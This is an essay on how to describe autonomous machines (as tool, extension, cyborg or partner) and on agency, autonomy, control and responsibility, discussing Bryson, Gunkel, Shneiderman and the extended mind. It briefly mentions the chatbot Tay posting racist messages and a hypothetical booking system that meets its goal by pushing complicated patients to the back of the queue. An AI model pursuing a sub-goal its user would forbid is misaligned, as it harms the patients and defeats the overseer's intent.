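# Tool, extension, cyborg or partner: how to describe the relation between people and autonomous machines

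## What do the four descriptions claim?

An autonomous system is a machine that carries out a task without step-by-step human direction, such as a self-driving car, a military drone, a stock-trading program or software that reads incoming mail and acts on it. Philosophers and engineers describe the relation between such a machine and the people around it in four main ways: as a tool, as an extension of its user, as one part of a merged human-machine being (a cyborg), or as a partner that cooperates with people. The choice of description affects how people assign responsibility. When an automated car hits a pedestrian, someone who regards the car as a tool will look for the person who misused it or built it badly, while someone who regards it as a partner has to ask what the car and the person in the seat were doing together and how much of the result that person is responsible for.

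A tool has no goals of its own, and people use it to pursue theirs. According to the instrumental theory of technology, every machine is a tool, however elaborate. An extension enlarges a capacity of its user, as a notebook enlarges memory. On a strong reading, which philosophers call the extended mind, the device literally becomes part of the user's mind. In a cyborg, feedback joins an organism and a device so closely that they work as one system. A partner is a distinct agent that acts jointly with a person, which means that the two share an intention and do not merely act side by side.

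Two questions separate these descriptions. Is the machine an agent? And where does the human agent end?

| Description | Is the machine an agent? | Where does the human agent end? |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | No | At the person; the machine stays outside |
| Extension | Not a separate one | On the strong reading, beyond the device, which belongs to the user's mind |
| Cyborg | Not on its own; person and device form one agent | At the edge of the joined system |
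| Partner | Yes | At the person; the machine is a second agent |

The table is a simplified way to sort the positions in this debate. Extension and cyborg are similar, but an extended user is still the same agent, only larger, whereas a cyborg is a new whole in which the person is one component. The table omits some positions. A police dog has goals and perceives its surroundings, but its handler still uses it, so it is an instrument without being a tool in the sense above. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, places supervised machines in the same category as the dog. Other writers treat a whole group of people and machines as a single agent, a hybrid collective.

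*Position* (2026) instead divides the relation between people and AI into three stages, from tool to social agent to part of the self, and puts the extended mind under "tool". Readers who assume that different authors mean the same thing by these labels will often be wrong.

### How researchers use the labels

Research in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computing systems, gives some idea of which descriptions are in use. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026) reviews 102 papers on AI and the self from fifteen conferences and journals. The reviewers found AI acting as a collaborative partner in 88 papers and as a bounded cognitive tool, under explicit human control, in 69. In 54 papers AI was an "intimate mirror" that supports people's self-reflection, and in 24 it was a "representative extension" that speaks or acts for its user in front of others.

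A paper could receive several of these codes, and the 102 papers received 235 in total, a little over two each. The tool code was given to 69 papers and the partner code to 88, so at least 55 papers, more than half, must have both. These papers presumably use the two descriptions for different functions of a system or different moments of its use.

The reviewers warn that their counts describe their own field's literature and not research at large. They selected papers about the self, excluded AI that works in the background, and stopped their search in July 2025. A collection of papers about the self probably leans towards the more intimate relations, since few people write about how tools like spam filters change who they are. After the team agreed on the codes, one reviewer coded all the papers, and the team did not calculate how closely independent coders would have agreed.

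The reviewers' labels also match the philosophical ones poorly. A "representative extension" is a proxy. *AI-Mediated Self* cites a study by Mun and colleagues in which people wanted software to answer online hate exactly as they would themselves, and software can do that without being part of anyone's mind. The extension that philosophers discuss is closer to what the reviewers call a tool, which they define as something that "extends reasoning and workflow". The reviewers have no separate code for the cyborg. The closest match is the "merged" end of a separate scale, which grades how far people take a system's contributions into their understanding of themselves. The scale runs from separated through coordinated and integrated to merged, and the reviewers concede that few papers fall at the merged end. A person might also feel merged with a chatbot even though no feedback loop joins the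 two into one working system, so the scale does not show whether anybody is a cyborg.

### What makes something an agent

The middle column of the table depends on the meaning of "agent", which computer scientists have never agreed on. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the word's varied uses back to the 1970s and find that the leading companies still define it differently. OpenAI defines agents by what the customer gets, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition stresses that a language model directs its own processes and its own use of software tools.

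The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer something more exact. On their account, which Köhler adopts, a system is an agent if it meets three conditions:

1. it has representational states, which depict how things are in its environment;
2. it has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be there;
3. it can process these states so that it intervenes suitably whenever the environment fails to match what it requires.

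Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, illustrates the idea with a robot whose only goal is to keep the glasses, cups and bottles on a table upright. When its sensors detect a bottle lying on its side, the robot rolls to it, grips it and sets it on its base, adjusting its movements to the bottle's size, shape, distance and direction. Like a thermostat, it detects a mismatch and acts to remove it. The robot may misjudge where an object lies in poor light or knock a glass off the edge, but it is still an agent as long as it is reliable in normal circumstances.

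Pursuing an end is not enough to make something an agent. A sunflower reliably turns to face the sun, but Pettit thinks it implausible to call the plant an agent. It lacks flexibility, since almost nothing varies for it except the sun's angle, whereas the robot must reach its goal by different movements in different situations. An ordinary household thermostat, which measures one quantity and operates one switch, is probably closer to the sunflower than to the robot.

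Lassiter and Bent describe "reactive" designs, which have no internal model of their surroundings and follow rules that link a stimulus directly to a response. A strict reading of the first condition excludes these designs, but Pettit reads it generously. He accepts any kind of representation, provided that perceptual input changes the system's state and the changed state then shapes what the system does.

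Köhler extends the account to software using functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. A belief that there is beer in the fridge, for example, is a state that is typically produced by seeing the beer and that, together with a desire for beer, typically leads a person to go to the fridge. A state in silicon could play that role just as a state in neurons could. Köhler therefore counts AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go, as an agent, because it has states that track the position on the board, a state that functions as the aim of winning, and the capacity to choose moves that bring it closer to winning. He assumes functionalism without defending it, so someone who rejects the theory has no reason to accept this extension.

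He also remarks that the conditions are easy to satisfy. *Artificial Intelligence and Agency* reports a stricter account by Swanepoel, who requires deliberative self-reflection, awareness of oneself in time, critical awareness of one's environment and the capacity to violate norms. She concludes that AI lacks at least two of the four. The disagreement is partly about how to use the word "agency". The looser conditions have a clear advantage for discussing machines, because they allow someone to say that a program pursues a goal without implying that it could be blamed.

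That last point separates minimal agents from moral agents. A moral agent, such as a psychologically normal adult, can understand reasons and criticism and can be responsible for what it does. A minimal agent, such as a dog or a small child, acts on goals but lacks the capacities that responsibility requires. Philosophers dispute what those capacities are, and Köhler takes no side. In *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation*, Coeckelbergh and Loh (2020) give the traditional list of communication, judgement and a demanding form of autonomy that includes knowing the consequences of one's actions. All of these come in degrees, so the line between minimal and moral agents may be less sharp than the names suggest. Like most philosophers who write on the question, Köhler assumes that current AI systems are minimal agents.

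### Two meanings of "autonomous"

A machine can be autonomous in the engineer's sense while having almost no autonomy in the philosopher's sense. For engineers, autonomy is a step beyond automation. Bächle explains in *The age of machine autonomy?* that an automatic system reacts to a simple threshold value. An automated system follows detailed rules that people wrote in advance. An autonomous system finds patterns in unfamiliar data and adapts to situations without step-by-step instructions for them. Philosophers took the word from the discussion of human freedom. Kant understood autonomy as self-legislation, in which a moral agent determines the principles of its own actions. *Constitutive Components for Human-Like Autonomous Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the engineers' sense weak autonomy, which means choosing the means to goals that come from outside. It calls the philosophers'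 sense strong autonomy, which includes setting one's own goals and values.

A self-driving car shows the difference between the two. It picks the lane and the speed, but its passenger picks the destination. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) does not call such a car autonomous. It classes a car as "delegated" if the owner sets the destination and can override the trip, and it calls an agent autonomous only when nobody retains authority over its task. This definition also differs from Kant's, because a machine would count as autonomous if its builder gave it its goals and then gave up all authority over it, even though the machine had chosen none of those goals.

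More agency also doesn't necessarily mean more autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design a system to operate without its user's involvement, and agency as the capacity to form and carry out an intention. A program that can only call a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has more autonomy and less agency than one that can browse, write and run code but keeps stopping to ask its user for advice. So an engineer who calls a machine autonomous isn't implying that it has free will or chooses its own final goals.

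### A constructed case

Suppose a physician lets a system read her clinic's referral letters and book the appointments. The system reads one patient's letter and gives him a date that is too late for his condition, and the delay harms him.

Control over a machine has at least five parts: directing it, noticing what it does, refusing its output, stopping it, and doing without it. The physician may have had some of these without the others. She may have directed the system well, with clear instructions on which symptoms go first, and still not have noticed one wrong date among hundreds. She may have a switch that stops all booking, but it does not help against an error she has not seen. She may be free to refuse any date the system proposes, yet employ nobody who could get through the letters by hand if it broke down.

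Engineers often grade control more coarsely. A person is "in the loop" if she initiates the machine's actions and "on the loop" if she can prevent or abort them. She is "out of the loop" if the machine no longer needs her control, although Bächle notes that people usually still monitor such machines. These grades cover directing, stopping and some noticing, but not whether anyone could manage without the machine.

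Feng and colleagues come closer with five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator plans the work herself, and the system acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion. A collaborator shares the planning, can edit what the system produces and can take over at any time. A consultant can pause the system and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over or correct the output directly. Feng and colleagues argue that the user's role is a decision for the developers and does not follow from how capable the system is. The same booking software could give the physician any of the five roles.

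The word "responsibility" also has several meanings. In an example from Coeckelbergh and Loh, the sun is responsible for melting candle wax only in the sense that it causes the melting. Moral responsibility means being answerable to other people, who can ask for an explanation and blame the responsible person if it fails. Responsibility also involves several parties and a set of norms. For example, a thief answers for a stolen book to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. If moral norms replace the criminal code, the same theft raises a moral question instead of a legal one. Legal liability follows the rules of a particular legal system and need not match blame. A manufacturer may owe damages for a defective product even though nobody in the firm acted badly, and a person may deserve blame for a broken promise that no court would consider.

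The causal question is easy to answer in the clinic case. The system's booking contributed to the harm, along with the illness and perhaps a vaguely worded letter. Liability would depend on the country and on the contracts between the clinic and its supplier. Moral responsibility is harder to place. If the system is at most a minimal agent, it cannot answer for the date it chose. The physician is answerable for her own actions, but she neither picked the date nor knew of it, and the developers never saw the letter. If none of them meets the conditions for responsibility although someone ought to be responsible, there is what philosophers call a responsibility gap. It is unclear whether this case contains one, because the facts so far do not include how often the system had made mistakes before, what the physician knew of them, or whether she could have caught this one in time.

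## Is an autonomous machine still a tool?

The quickest answer to the clinic case is that the booking system is a tool, so some person is responsible for the wrong date. According to the instrumental theory of technology, the same is true of every machine, from a corkscrew to a self-driving car. This view fits common sense and most existing law, but machines that do work that used to require another person raise doubts about it.

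### Living and lifeless instruments

Aristotle gave an early version of the theory in *Politics*, where he divided instruments into living and lifeless ones. For a ship's pilot, the rudder is a lifeless instrument and the lookout is a living one, and for the head of a household, a slave is an "animated instrument". Aristotle then imagined instruments that worked by themselves, either on command or by anticipating what their owner wanted. If shuttles wove cloth and lyres played on their own, he thought, masters would need no slaves.

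This idea of an instrument is much broader than the idea of a tool. The look-out has goals of his own and counts as an instrument only because the pilot uses him, whereas a tool in the strict sense has no goals. The self-moving shuttle is hard to classify because it does the same job as an ordinary shuttle, but Aristotle compared it with the slave it would replace. People still disagree over whether to compare automated cars with older cars or with drivers.

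Martin Heidegger gave the theory its modern wording. In *The Question Concerning Technology* he starts from two statements he thinks everyone knows, that technology is a means to an end and that it is a human activity. They belong together because people set the ends, and make and use the means to them. He calls the two together the instrumental and anthropological definition of technology.

Heidegger accepted the definition as correct but found it shallow. In a passage that the online course platform FutureLearn quotes from the essay, he says that a correct statement need not reveal what a thing essentially is. Andrew Feenberg's *The Question Concerning Technê* contrasts the instrumental account, which concerns how technology fulfils human desires, with Heidegger's "ontological" one. Roughly, Heidegger thought modern technology leads people to see the whole world as a stock of resources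 to be used. That is a criticism of a culture, and it does little to help decide who is responsible for a wrong date.

Heidegger's example of the hammer, from *Being and Time* (1927), is more useful here. A carpenter who is hammering well attends to the work and hardly notices the hammer unless it breaks or goes missing. The user of a spam filter notices it even less, but because it works without her rather than because she is busy using it. She may therefore never learn that it deleted a letter she wanted, whereas the carpenter feels a bad blow at once.

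Written out as an argument, the theory runs like this:

1. A tool has no ends of its own.
2. Whoever sets the ends that a tool serves answers for the result.
3. Every machine is a tool, and only people set its ends.
4. So a person answers for whatever a machine does, usually its user and sometimes its maker.

The second premise needs more support than it usually gets. A passenger who asks a taxi driver to take her to the station sets the goal of the trip, but if the driver carelessly hits a cyclist, the driver is responsible. The premise holds for a hammer because a hammer can't take responsibility in the carpenter's place. A guard dog can't take responsibility for a bite either, so people hold its owner responsible, even though the dog has goals. The argument's conclusion may therefore survive even if the first premise fails, because showing that a machine has goals doesn't show that the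 machine, or nobody, is responsible for what it does.

### Bryson's proposal

*Robots Should Be Slaves*, by the computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2010), is one of the best-known recent defences of the tool view. Bryson defines a robot broadly, as any artificial entity in the real world that turns perception into action. This definition includes a digital assistant that listens and talks, which Bryson is willing to call an agent but not a person.

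She asks which metaphor people should use for their relation to such machines, and she judges metaphors by whether they are accurate and appropriate. An accurate metaphor matches what engineers really produce, and an appropriate one helps people make good decisions about what to build and how to sell it.

Her case for accuracy is that people design, manufacture, own and operate robots. They determine a robot's goals, either directly or by specifying its intelligence or how it acquires that intelligence, and robots would not exist without deliberate human decisions. A robot can be a servant without being a person. It also avoids the main difficulty with human servants, who have desires and interests they deserve to pursue. A robot cannot feel frustrated unless someone gives it goals it cannot reach, and even then it need not mind unless someone programs it to find frustration distressing.

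Bryson argues that the metaphor is appropriate because the rival metaphor, the robot as companion, does harm. People who treat robots as companions spend time and affection on them that they could have spent on other people. She had seen how easily people make this mistake. In the 1990s she worked at MIT on a humanoid robot, which Molinsky describes in *The Robot Uprising* as a torso without arms. The robot did not work at all, but well-educated colleagues still told her, unprompted, that it would be unethical to unplug it.

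Bryson applies the same argument to institutions. If people can blame a battlefield robot for deaths, the commanders who sent it escape blame. She compares this with calling the privates at Abu Ghraib, the Iraqi prison where US soldiers abused detainees, "bad apples", although ultimate responsibility lay with the chain of command. Her civilian example is an unstaffed railway station that works well on most days. When a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, however, nobody is there to apologise or arrange a taxi to the airport. She wants the ordinary rule for tools to apply in all such cases, so that the operator is responsible for the damage and the manufacturer is responsible if it made the machine badly.

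Builders therefore have a duty to back up a robot's memory continuously, mass-produce its body so that it is easy to replace, avoid giving it a human shape where they can, and let owners access the program beneath the friendly interface. These measures are meant to ensure that nobody ever hesitates over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building.

These duties would make little sense if Bryson were only describing what robots are. In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson (2016) explicitly treats "patiency", the status of a being to which others owe moral consideration, as something people decide to grant. Some cultures already grant it to particular books and flags, so they could grant it to machines too, and no discovery about machines will settle whether they should. People choose both the moral rules and the design of the machines that the rules cover. Bryson assumes that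 a moral system should be coherent and disturb existing norms as little as possible, and concludes that "we are therefore obliged not to build AI we are obliged to".

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council adopted a similar position in 2011. Its principles, which Bryson helped to write, describe robots as tools and products and name humans as the responsible agents. They also require that it always be possible to find out who is legally responsible for a robot, as it is for a car.

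Because Bryson is making a proposal, a robot that suffered would show that its builder had done wrong, but it would not refute her. Bryson says little, though, about what people would owe such a robot. She considers the possibility that useful intelligence will turn out to require pain and social striving. She thinks there is no evidence for this so far, and that if it were ever demonstrated, society should stop and deliberate before deciding how much agency to permit.

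The 2010 chapter also uses "moral agency" to mean being owed obligations, which is easy to confuse with being responsible for one's actions. People have many obligations to a baby but don't hold it responsible for what it does. Similarly, someone could believe that a future robot deserves protection from cruelty and still hold its maker responsible for its actions. So a reader can accept Bryson's view of responsibility without accepting her view of what people owe to robots.

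### The word "slave"

The obvious objection to the chapter's title is that slaves were people. The word "slave" also works against Bryson's thesis, because slavery treated persons as property. Calling a robot a slave therefore suggests that it is someone who can be wronged, which she wants to deny. In Aristotle's terms, the word classes the robot as a living tool, like the look-out man, when her argument requires a lifeless one, like the rudder.

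Bryson explains in the chapter that by "slaves" she means "servants you own", not people. In *Clones should not be slaves*, Bryson (2015) adds that she had assumed people agree that humans cannot be slaves, so she thought the word clearly asserted that robots are not human. She later realised that nobody can use the word without invoking its human history, and she stopped using the line in talks. In a 2021 update, she notes that electrical engineers had long used "master" and "slave" for parts of a system and were reconsidering the terms.

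Bryson stopped using the word "slave" but kept her argument. She considers the robots in Karel Čapek's play *Rossum's Universal Robots* and the film *Blade Runner* to be modified clones, and thinks owning them would be wrong. When someone objected on Twitter that calling a sentient robot a slave would be demeaning, she agreed that nobody should own a moral subject. But she replied that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects.

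Petersen (2007) is more permissive in *The ethics of robot servitude*. He imagines artificial creatures with intelligence comparable to a human's and defends using them as unpaid labour, even if their designers made them want to serve. The usual objection is that the same reasoning would allow people to engineer humans who are eager to serve. Bryson's proposal avoids this objection because she would not let anyone build the creatures Petersen describes.

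### Three kinds of machine that strain the theory

The philosopher David Gunkel thinks that the instrumental theory has limits, and that autonomous technology, machine learning and social robots put it under strain.

The analysis of autonomous technology builds on Karl Marx's distinction between tools and machines. A worker uses a tool, but a machine, once set going, uses its own tools to perform the operations the worker used to perform, and so takes the worker's place. A self-driving car is still a car, but it replaces the driver. In February 2016 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration told Google that it would interpret the "driver" of the company's planned vehicle as the self-driving system, not any of the occupants.

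But a machine can replace a person and still be a tool. Bryson points out that machines took over the washing from servants, and a washing machine is clearly a tool. In its letter, the agency decided only what was driving the car under a definition in vehicle rules, not whether software can owe anyone damages. The car differs from the washing machine because its software now does the part of the driver's job that required judgement about other people's safety.

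The makers of a machine-learning system cannot always foresee what it will do. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, made moves that its own engineers could not predict. That same month, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations with the public and was soon posting racist messages. Microsoft first blamed a coordinated effort by some users, then apologised and said it would bring Tay back only when it could better anticipate malicious intent. If nobody could foresee or control a particular output, there may be a responsibility gap.

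Bryson rejects the idea that this excuses designers. They may not know what each part of a trained network represents, but they understand the principles of optimisation behind it, and they have a duty to watch for unexpected effects. She compares the robot to a dog or a car that kills a child. The owner may well be guilty of negligence or manslaughter, though not murder. Her reply fits the case of Tay very well, because Microsoft could foresee, without predicting any single message, that strangers on the internet would try to corrupt a program that copied them. The reply is weaker when a maker has taken every reasonable precaution and harm still follows, because negligence requires a failure to take care.

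A 2014 promotional film for Jibo, a talking social robot for the home, placed it somewhere between the family's possessions and the people in the family photograph. US soldiers in Iraq and Afghanistan gave names and battlefield promotions to their PackBots, which are small tracked robots, and some risked their lives to protect them. Gunkel worries about what happens to people who experience a robot as a companion but treat it as a mere thing. He doesn't claim that the robots feel anything. His concern resembles Immanuel Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because of its effect on how people treat each other.

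Bryson calls a version of this the best argument she knows against her position. Her remedy is transparency: owners should be able to find out how a robot works, so that they can enjoy it like a character in a novel while knowing that it is not a person. This looks optimistic, since the soldiers presumably knew that a PackBot was a machine and felt affection for it anyway. Still, affection does not give a machine ends of its own. The soldiers' behaviour suggests that people will find it hard to treat some machines as tools, but it does not settle whether those machines are tools.

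Gunkel distinguishes three responses to these difficulties and does not choose between them. The first is to apply the instrumental theory anyway, as Bryson does. This keeps responsibility with people, but Gunkel thinks it might make companies reluctant to release systems that learn. That caution might be an advantage, given what happened with Tay, and he allows that it could resemble the safety testing of medicines. The second response, machine ethics, is to build machines that respond to moral considerations and to assign them some responsibility, as the law does with companies. But a machine may follow moral rules without caring about anyone, and critics have compared the result to a psychopath. The third response spreads responsibility over a network of people and devices. This suits complicated accidents, but someone still has to decide which part of the network is responsible for what,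 and the people involved have a motive to blame other parts of it.

### Does choosing sub-goals make a difference?

Autonomous machines set goals all the time. A car on its way to the station adopts the goal of changing lanes, then passing a lorry, then finding a way round a closed road. The machine pursues these sub-goals because they help it reach a goal it already has. The passenger chose none of them and may not notice them.

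If the first premise means that nothing inside a tool works as a goal, then an autonomous car is not a tool. Neither is Pettit's bottle-righting robot, even though an engineer gave it its goal. Bryson grants that an autonomous robot has, by definition, its own motivational structure and its own mechanisms for making decisions.

Her version of the premise is that all of a robot's goals derive from people's goals, because people choose its motivations and design its decision-making. A robot can have sub-goals without contradicting this version. The car has the goal of passing the lorry only because the passenger wants to reach the station.

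"Derive" can mean two things. Suppose the physician tells her booking system to keep waiting times short on average, and the system does this by booking simple cases early and pushing complicated ones to the end of the queue. This sub-goal derives from her goal in the sense that the system adopted it as a means to what she asked for, but not in the sense that it follows from anything she would accept. She would have forbidden it if she had thought of it. The first premise, as Bryson reads it, still holds here, but the second now looks doubtful, because the physician set the goal but neither chose nor foresaw the means that caused the harm.

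Where a goal came from is also a poor test of whose goal it is. People get many of their desires from evolution and their parents, and the desires are still theirs. If a machine's goals belong to someone else, this is more likely because that person can inspect them, change them or switch the machine off. The tool view then depends on continuing control, which a maker can lose.

Bryson comes close to admitting this when she argues against handing the future over to machines. She says that a machine able to learn by itself would soon come to prefer things that suit machines and not people. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that all robots' goals derive from people, unless "derive" only means that people caused them. Her best answer is the practical one, that nobody should build such an agent or let it run unchecked.

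The word "tool", in its strict sense, fits a hammer and probably a thermostat, but not a self-driving car. "Instrument", Köhler's preferred word for supervised machines, fits the car better.

### Supertools

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman is a prominent current defender of the tool view among people who design software. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) reviews sixty years of thinking about people and computers and contrasts Shneiderman with a tradition that goes back to J.C.R. Licklider, who in 1960 wanted people to think with a computer as they would with a colleague. Shneiderman asks designers to replace the image of "intelligent autonomous teammates" with that of "powerful tool-like appliances", which he calls supertools.

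Bryson is mainly concerned with who gets the blame, whereas Shneiderman is mainly concerned with how the description affects what gets built. In Tong's account of Shneiderman's argument, designers who think of the machine as a teammate will imitate human conversation and make it less clear who is responsible, while those who think of it as a supertool will aim for predictable results and for users who feel capable.

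Shneiderman also argues that more automation need not mean less control. He treats the two as separate scales, so a device can score high on both. Tong's example is a modern digital camera, which senses light and stabilises the image by itself but still lets the photographer decide what the picture looks like.

High automation and high control go together most easily when a person can inspect the results quickly and nothing irreversible happens first. A camera's user sees each picture within a second and can delete the bad ones before anyone else sees them. Of the five parts of control, she has directing, refusing and stopping, and she notices most faults, although she probably couldn't process the images by hand if the electronics failed. The booking system, by contrast, sends out hundreds of dates, and each one affects a patient. A supertool version would presumably show the physician its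 proposed dates and wait for her approval. If she checks them all carefully, she has much of the old work back. If she checks only the doubtful ones, the system has to pick them out, and she won't see any that it misses.

Tong, who works for the company NEOLAF, criticises the tool view. He reports that people working with AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgements and decisions, but better on creating content. He blames the worse results partly on people trusting machines too much or too little and on the gradual loss of their own skills, and he argues that lasting gains will come when AI becomes an internal part of its user's thinking. If he is right, designers who keep the machine separate from the user's thinking are giving up performance. But a hammer is still a tool when someone uses it badly. Poor results from joint work are a reason to redesign the machine or retrain the user,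 but they don't settle which of the four descriptions is true.

### Does humanising a machine misplace the blame?

As part of her warning, Bryson says she thinks that when people see a machine as something like a person, they shift responsibility onto it and away from the humans who should bear it. Experiments could test this claim.

*Who Is to Blame?* (Matsui and Koike, 2021) summarises some earlier experiments that lend some support to her view. In one, by Serenko, users assigned more responsibility to a software agent when it seemed more autonomous. In another, by Kim and Hinds, people blamed a robot more for a failure if it had started work by itself than if it had waited for a command. The second result may not show a mistake, because a robot that starts by itself does contribute more to what happens. An experiment by Miyake and colleagues suggests the opposite pattern: people who lost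 a game with a partner tended to blame the partner more when they thought it had less agency.

Matsui and Koike varied only the machine's appearance. They recruited 319 people in Japan through a crowdsourcing site to play an online game with a virtual agent. The agent introduced itself in a short film and proposed that they do their best together. In each round, player and agent listened to a sound, such as a key dropping, and each chose one of four answers. The game was supposed to continue only if both were right, but it always ended after three rounds, whatever the player chose. The agent then announced, "Oh, you or I made a mistake," and the player could not know which of them had. Players rated their own responsibility and the agent's from 0 to 100, where the two numbers did not have to add up to 100, and said who they thought had made the mistake.

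| Agent's appearance | Players | Own responsibility (mean) | Agent's responsibility (mean) | Thought the mistake was their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (voice and subtitles) | 60 | 44.08 | 46.75 | 48% |
| Human-like | 59 | 45.85 | 48.58 | 54% |
| Robot-like | 69 | 37.46 | 51.54 | 36% |
| Dog-like | 59 | 45.53 | 41.97 | 39% |
| Angel-like | 72 | 53.19 | 41.17 | 56% |

Players blamed themselves least with the robot-like agent and most with the angel-like one. That gap of almost 16 points was the only statistically significant difference in self-blame between any two appearances. How much players blamed the agent did not differ significantly across the five groups, and differences in their answers about who made the mistake fell just short of significance (p = 0.07).

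At face value, this result conflicts with Bryson's expectation that a humanised machine will draw blame away from people. Here people took more blame with an angel that had a human form than with an obvious robot. Matsui and Koike explain this by "defensive attribution", the tendency to be lenient towards someone who resembles oneself. If that were right, the human-like agent should have had the same effect, but its difference from the robot-like one, about 8 points, was not significant.

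The researchers also relate blame to the "agency" and "experience" that people perceive in each agent, but I'd put no weight on that part of the study. They define experience as the ability to feel things like hunger and pleasure, yet they count the questions about fear and pleasure towards agency and the questions about memory and morality towards experience. They also calculate the correlations from averages for only five agents.

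The experiment tests Bryson's warning only indirectly. All five agents spoke, introduced themselves and offered to play as a partner, so none of the players encountered the machine as a tool. Players could blame only themselves or the agent, not the people who made the game, who were in fact responsible for every loss. Yet Bryson's main fear is that manufacturers, commanders and companies will escape blame. A better test would describe the same system to some people as a tool and to others as an agent, have it cause a more serious harm, and let participants blame its maker or operator as well.

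Apparent autonomy and human looks may also affect blame differently. The experiments by Serenko and by Kim and Hinds suggest that people blame a machine when it seems to act on its own initiative, and a plain metal box can seem to do that. Bryson's railway station example fits this better than it fits her warning about humanising machines, because nobody mistakes a ticket machine for a person. The passenger who misses her flight finds no one to answer for it because the company removed the staff, and describing the ticket machine with a better metaphor would not change that.

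## When does a device become part of its user's mind?

The tool view assumes that a machine stays outside the person who uses it. Some philosophers doubt this about devices that people rely on heavily, and the idea behind their doubt is older than computers. In 1877 the German philosopher Ernst Kapp proposed that toolmakers unconsciously copy human organs, so that a hook has the shape of a bent finger and a bowl has the shape of a cupped hand. In the 1960s the Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan described technologies as extensions of the body and the senses, such as the wheel extending the foot and clothing extending the skin. He also thought that extending an organ numbs it, much as people now worry that software will weaken the skills it replaces.

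Neither idea requires a device to be part of anyone's mind. A bowl can copy a hand and do some of its work while remaining a separate object. Some recent uses of the word "extension" don't require it either. Noller (2024) argues in *Extended human agency* that AI is more than a tool because people pursue their everyday purposes through it and because their own writing becomes part of its training data. But people who write letters to a newspaper also shape it, and it doesn't become part of them.

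Noller borrows a more useful distinction from the philosopher Don Ihde, between devices a person looks through, such as glasses, and devices a person has to read, such as a thermometer. Glasses seem more likely to count as part of their user, yet the best-known argument that minds extend into devices is about a notebook, which its owner has to read.

### Otto's notebook

*The Extended Mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) makes a claim about thinking and then a bolder one about beliefs. The philosopher Gertler considers the second claim more contentious.

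Their main example of thinking is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. The cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about 1,000 milliseconds in the imagination but only about 300 with the rotate button, including the time to select it. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits, as well as to line it up.

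Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player whose brain implant rotates shapes as fast as the button does. It seems natural to say that the implant does part of the player's thinking. The button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is its location. Their general rule, now known as the parity principle, is that a part of the world is part of a person's thinking if it does something that people would readily call thinking if it happened in the head.

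A sceptic who is sure that the button is outside the player's thinking could use the same comparison to conclude that the implant is outside it too, merely in a convenient place. The principle rules out treating the two differently just because of their location, but it doesn't settle which intuition to give up.

The claim about beliefs rests on an example of two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. She believed this even before she thought about it, since most beliefs sit in memory until needed. Philosophers call these standing beliefs. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto also believed the museum was there before he looked, because the notebook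 entry did for him what memory did for Inga.

Clark and Chalmers argue that saying Otto only believed the address was in his notebook adds a pointless step. Nobody explains Inga's walk by saying she believed the address was in her memory, and because Otto uses his notebook all day, the same step would have to be added to every explanation of what he does. They don't insist that ordinary usage supports them. Like Bryson on robots, they are partly proposing that people should use a word differently. If "belief" covered cases like Otto's, they argue, it would name a more unified and useful category.

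Clark and Chalmers also answer several smaller objections. A thief could take Otto's notebook, but a surgeon could also tamper with Inga's brain. Otto can't read the notebook in the shower, but a belief can persist while its holder is unable to use it, as Inga's do when she sleeps. Otto has to see the entry, whereas Inga simply recalls the street, but the robot in the film *The Terminator* recalls information by seeing it displayed in his field of vision, and it is still his memory. These replies don't imply that Otto's consciousness extends into the notebook, and Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend entirely on what is inside the head.

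Four features of the case make it convincing, in their view:

1. the notebook is a constant in Otto's life, and he rarely acts without consulting it where its information would be relevant;
2. the information is directly available without difficulty;
3. he automatically endorses the information when he retrieves it;
4. he consciously endorsed it at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook because he did.

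They are least sure of the fourth, since a person can perhaps acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or through tampering with memory.

### A notebook, a phone and a language model

| Condition | Otto's notebook | A phone | A language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant use | Yes | Yes for some things, such as phone numbers and routes | For a few users, or for a few tasks |
| Easy access | Yes, apart from the shower and the dark | Yes, while it has power and the user can find the entry | Usually, while the service runs |
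| Automatic endorsement | Yes | Usually for the user's own entries, less often for web pages | By some users, but careful ones check |
| Past endorsement | Yes | Yes for what the user saved, no for what she has never read | No, for a newly generated answer |

The notebook passes because the example was made to pass. An ordinary diary might not, if its owner often acts without opening it.

It makes more sense to ask whether a particular entry on a phone is part of its owner's mind than to ask about the whole phone. A door code that she typed in and looks up every day meets all four conditions, while a web page she has never opened fails most of them. Clark and Chalmers similarly thought that the Internet would fail on several counts unless the user was unusually reliant on computers and trusting of them, but that certain files on a person's own machine might qualify.

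Language models, which generate text in answer to a request, score low in the table and also lack fixed entries like those in Otto's notebook. His entry gives the address as 53rd Street whether or not he opens the notebook, so it makes sense to say that he believed it all along. A model composes its answer when somebody asks, and a different wording may produce a different answer, so it is hard to say what belief the user had before she typed the question. The Tetris button is a better comparison, because a model could take part in a person's thinking while she uses it without storing any of her beliefs in between.

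The physician's booking system is an even worse candidate, because it acts without her and she may never see the dates it picks. Otto consults his notebook to make his own decisions, whereas people buy autonomous systems mainly to avoid making the decisions themselves. A machine therefore resembles the notebook less as it does more by itself.

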